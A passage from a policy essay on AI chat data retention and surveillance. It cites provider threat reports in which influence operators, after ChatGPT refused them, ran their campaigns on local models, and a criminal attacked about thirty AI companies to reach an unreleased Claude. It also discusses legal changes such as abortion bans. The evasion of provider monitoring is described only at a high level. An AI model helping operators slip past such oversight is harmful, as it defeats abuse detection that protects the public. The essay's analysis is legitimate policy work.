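The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports on similar operations mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the operators ran locally.

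The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. The videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those platforms probably did more to limit the harm in this case than OpenAI did.

AI may also be only one part of an operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America that published research by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Banning the Russians' ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped that research.

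Yet many capable attackers want the American models. Two Chinese-origin networks used ChatGPT in 2026 even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI says it can't tell why. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher running a local model alongside Claude while building software to suppress air defences. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. That much effort suggests the criminal had no easy substitute for it.

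These cases suggest that attackers more often use local models alongside hosted ones than switch to them completely, so a ban probably slows attackers down without stopping them. The Yemeni engineers, for example, had already built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude. But the cases understate how many attackers rely on local models, because AI companies never see those who used them from the start.

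This weakens the argument for long retention in particular. The main reason to keep months of history is to catch patient, well-organised attackers, who are also the people best able to leave monitored services. Someone who types a threat on impulse is unlikely to set up a private server first, and a company can catch that threat without an old archive.

### Do the rules survive a change of government?

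The clearest recent example of a legal change that made old data more dangerous is the US Supreme Court's June 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, after which several states soon banned it. A state can't punish someone for an act that was legal at the time, but old records can still affect how investigators see a later act. One participant in the study by Kaleva and colleagues imagined asking a chatbot about abortion out of curiosity, then having a miscarriage, and somebody reading the earlier question as proof of an abortion. Another lived in a state where abortion was legal but still didn't want her questions on file in case a government demanded them later.

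Other rules have also changed quickly, some towards more surveillance and some towards less. *Chatrie* strengthened users' rights. Within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge killings, OpenAI made it easier to refer users to the police. Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from its most capable models in June 2026 and had partly restored it by November. A later administration could also, without asking Congress, drop the Justice Department's promise to use its expanded Section 702 powers narrowly.

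The evidence gives little reason to assume that today's limits will still apply when someone asks for today's records. A safety score that Anthropic keeps for seven years will still be on file after at least one presidential election. Constitutional rulings are harder to undo than company policies or official promises, but courts can narrow them. A new government can change any of these rules, but it can't obtain conversations that have been deleted.
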